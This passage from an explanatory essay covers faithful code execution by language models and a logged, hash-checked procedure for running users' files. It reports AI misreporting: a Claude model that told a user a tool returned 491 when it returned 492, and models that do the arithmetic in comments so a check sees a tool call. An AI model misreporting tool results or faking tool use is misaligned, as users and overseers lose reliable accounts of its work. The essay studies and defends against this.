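The log needs a careful reading too. Chen and colleagues noticed that a model without solved examples in its prompt sometimes did its reasoning in the program's comments instead of in the code, and they made the comment sign `#` less probable to prevent it. Carried to the extreme, the habit would produce this:

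```python
# the loop adds 4 + 7 + 2 + 5 = 18
print(18)
```

The interpreter ran this program, and its output was 18, but the model did the calculation. A check that only looks for a tool call would pass this program.

### Overriding an output that looks wrong

Even after the code runs correctly, the model still has to report the result. In its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic describes a case in which the model misreported a tool's output. The testers gave the model a mathematics problem and a tool that returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

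Anthropic then traced which internal computations had led to the reply. The model had worked out 491 while reading the description of the program, before it called the tool. When it wrote its answer, that earlier result influenced its output more strongly than the 492 from the tool. The researchers found no sign that an intention to deceive had caused the substitution, though internal features related to deception became active just after it. They did not report how often the behaviour occurs.

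In that case, the model had the right number despite the tool's wrong result. The same mechanism would be harmful with a buggy program, because a model can work out 18 from the name and description of `total` before the interpreter returns 14.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse problem, in which models accept false outputs. Fourteen models used a code tool to evaluate 300 arithmetic expressions. After each successful run, the researchers changed every number in the output by 1 to 100%, and in half of the problems they also reversed its sign. On average, the models gave the false number as their answer 35.5% of the time, from 4.9% for Meta's Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. Some of the other answers may have been plain mistakes rather than deliberate overrides. The six models that the researchers tested with unaltered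 outputs were right 99.8% of the time, so they hardly ever rejected a result that looked normal.

The true output of a buggy program often looks wrong. As the sum of [4, 7, 2, 5], 14 is about as far off as many of the falsified numbers. A model that rejects false outputs, which is the better behaviour in that experiment, might therefore also reject 14 when it is the program's real output. But a model that treats the question as one about the code has no reason to expect a correct sum. Nobody seems to have counted how often models overrule the real output of buggy code, but *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) includes a prompt for sorting answers to mathematics problems by whether the model followed its own reasoning over the code's output, followed the output, or faced no conflict between them. The same sorting would work on logs of buggy programs.

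Two further results from Yang and colleagues affect how to set up a run:

- An instruction to compare tool results with prior knowledge lowered the adoption of false outputs from 40.2% to 31.2% on average across six models, and an instruction to verify doubtful results with more tool calls lowered it to 30.4%. For buggy code, the comparison with prior knowledge is the wrong advice, because it invites the intended answer. More calls do no harm as long as each one runs the original file.
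- When the false outputs came from the user's message instead of a tool call, the same six models adopted them in only 1.8% of cases. The two situations differed in other ways as well, but a person who pastes a surprising output into a chat shouldn't assume that the model will accept it.

### A safe procedure

These failures have a common remedy, which is to take the copying and the reporting away from the model. The following arrangement does that.

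1. Software saves the user's file as it arrives and computes its hash, a short string that changes if even one character of the file does.
2. The model's tool accepts a file name, a function name and an input, but no code. The model refers to the file and never retypes it.
3. Before each run, the software computes the hash again and compares the two.
4. The software runs the file and logs the raw output, including any error message.
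5. The user sees the logged output beside the model's explanation, and the software flags any value in the explanation that contradicts the log.

In Python, the middle of it can look like this:

```python
import hashlib, json, subprocess, sys
from pathlib import Path

CALL = """
import json, runpy, sys
path, name, args = sys.argv[1:]
f = runpy.run_path(path)[name]
print("returned", repr(f(*json.loads(args))))
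"""

def run_original(path, name, args, saved_hash):
    found = hashlib.sha256(Path(path).read_bytes()).hexdigest()
    if found != saved_hash:
        raise ValueError("this is not the file the user supplied")
    command = [sys.executable, "-c", CALL, path, name, json.dumps(args)]
    try:
        run = subprocess.run(command, stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL,
                             capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=5)
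        result = {"output": run.stdout, "errors": run.stderr}
    except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
        result = {"output": None, "errors": "not finished after 5 seconds"}
    entry = {"hash": found, "function": name, "input": args,
             "python": sys.version, **result}
    with open("runs.log", "a") as log:
        log.write(json.dumps(entry) + "\n")
    return result
```

If `total.py` holds the function, `run_original("total.py", "total", [[4, 7, 2, 5]], saved_hash)` logs `returned 14`. The outer brackets enclose the list of arguments, which here contains one list. The hash covers only the file, so the log also records the function and its input, because a model could still call a different function or pass the wrong input.

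If a chat service can't pass a file by reference, the user can save the code the model sent and compare it with the original using a diff, which lists the lines that differ. Changed spacing and deleted comments clutter a diff without affecting the run. For Python, comparing the output of `ast.dump(ast.parse(text))` for the two versions avoids this clutter because the output contains only each program's grammatical structure. The comparison still detects the difference between `range(1, len(xs))` and `range(len(xs))`.

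The model can still explain the result after the run, and an error in its explanation can't alter the log.

### What one run leaves open

Running a program written by a stranger or a model is risky. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system runs model-written code as if it were always harmless, and that real use would need safeguards. The script above limits only the running time, so the program can still delete files or send data over the network. It therefore belongs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment such as a virtual machine with no network access, no private files and a limit on memory. However, the sandbox can change the result. A program that downloads a price list will fail there with a connection error, which is its literal output in the sandbox but not on the user's computer.

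The file `total.py` only defines a function, so running it prints nothing, and someone has to choose how to call the function. If the user gave no list, the model may invent one, and the answer should then state the list it used. The script gives the program no keyboard input, so a program that asks for some stops with an `EOFError` instead of waiting. The script also passes inputs as JSON, a common text format for data, which turns the number 1 into the text "1" when the number is a dictionary key. A function that looks up the number would then crash on an input that works in the original setting.

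A time limit can't prove that a loop is endless. If the limit is five seconds, the accurate report is that the program had not finished after five seconds. For a program that uses no random numbers, clock or other outside information, the same state always leads to the same next one. If a recording shows that such a program's complete state, including its position in the code, occurred twice, the program will never finish. This check doesn't catch every endless loop, because a loop with a counter that grows forever never repeats a state.

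The version of the language can also change the result. In Python 2, `7 / 2` gives 3, and in Python 3 it gives 3.5. A script written for Python 2 may run in Python 3 without an error and return different numbers. The log should therefore include the versions of Python and any libraries the program uses, and the person asking should say which version they mean.

A program with random elements has no single correct output. Fixing the seed, the starting value of the random number generator, makes a run repeatable but shows only one possible result. Twenty runs without a fixed seed better show how the results vary. Output can also vary unexpectedly in a program that never asks for a random number. Python can order a set of words differently each time the program starts, so a function that returns the "first" item may return the same word throughout one session and a different word in the next.

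### When nothing can run the text as written

Pseudocode, an informal mixture of code and ordinary language, has no interpreter. Someone has to translate it first, and each translation settles questions that the text left open. Here is `total` in a textbook style:

```text
s ← 0
for i from 1 to length(xs)
    s ← s + xs[i]
return s
```

Whether this is correct depends on two conventions, the number of the first position in a list and whether "to" includes the last number. The four combinations give four results on [4, 7, 2, 5]:

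| First position | "to" includes the last number | Python loop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | `for i in range(1, len(xs) + 1): s += xs[i-1]` | 18 |
| 1 | no | `for i in range(1, len(xs)): s += xs[i-1]` | 13 |
| 0 | yes | `for i in range(1, len(xs) + 1): s += xs[i]` | IndexError |
| 0 | no | `for i in range(1, len(xs)): s += xs[i]` | 14 |

The text has no single literal answer until someone states the rules. A model that picks the first row may be following the usual textbook conventions or may be using the reading that makes the program work, and the interpreter will run whichever version it receives.

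A translation therefore needs its own tests, and four kinds are practical. Writing one line of Python for each line of pseudocode, where possible, makes it easier for a reader to compare the two line by line.

The first kind uses small inputs whose results a person works out by hand under the stated rules. Each input has to give a different result under each possible reading. The list [4, 7, 2, 5] does this for all four readings, but with the list [4], the second and fourth rows both give 0.

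Another test is to remove the original's title and description, have two people or models translate it independently, and run both translations on many inputs. If the outputs differ for any input, that points to a line with more than one reading. Agreement is weaker evidence, particularly between two copies of the same model, which may misread a line in the same way.

A tester can check for silent repair by deliberately changing the pseudocode. For example, if the tester changes "from 1" to "from 2" in the rules of the first row, a faithful translation skips the 4 and returns 14. If the translator still produces a program that returns 18, it is translating what the pseudocode was meant to do instead of what it says. The same test works for a model that only has to copy code.

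Finally, the tester can translate the Python back into plain sentences without looking at the pseudocode, then compare those sentences with the pseudocode. This tends to expose added steps, such as a check for an empty list that was not in the original.

Some lines cannot be translated into Python, such as an office procedure's instruction to reject applications that look incomplete. Chain of Code's division of labour suits these lines. Python handles the order of the steps and the counting, and the model or a person makes the judgement, which the log should record as a judgement. Two runs of the same code can differ because the judgements can differ.
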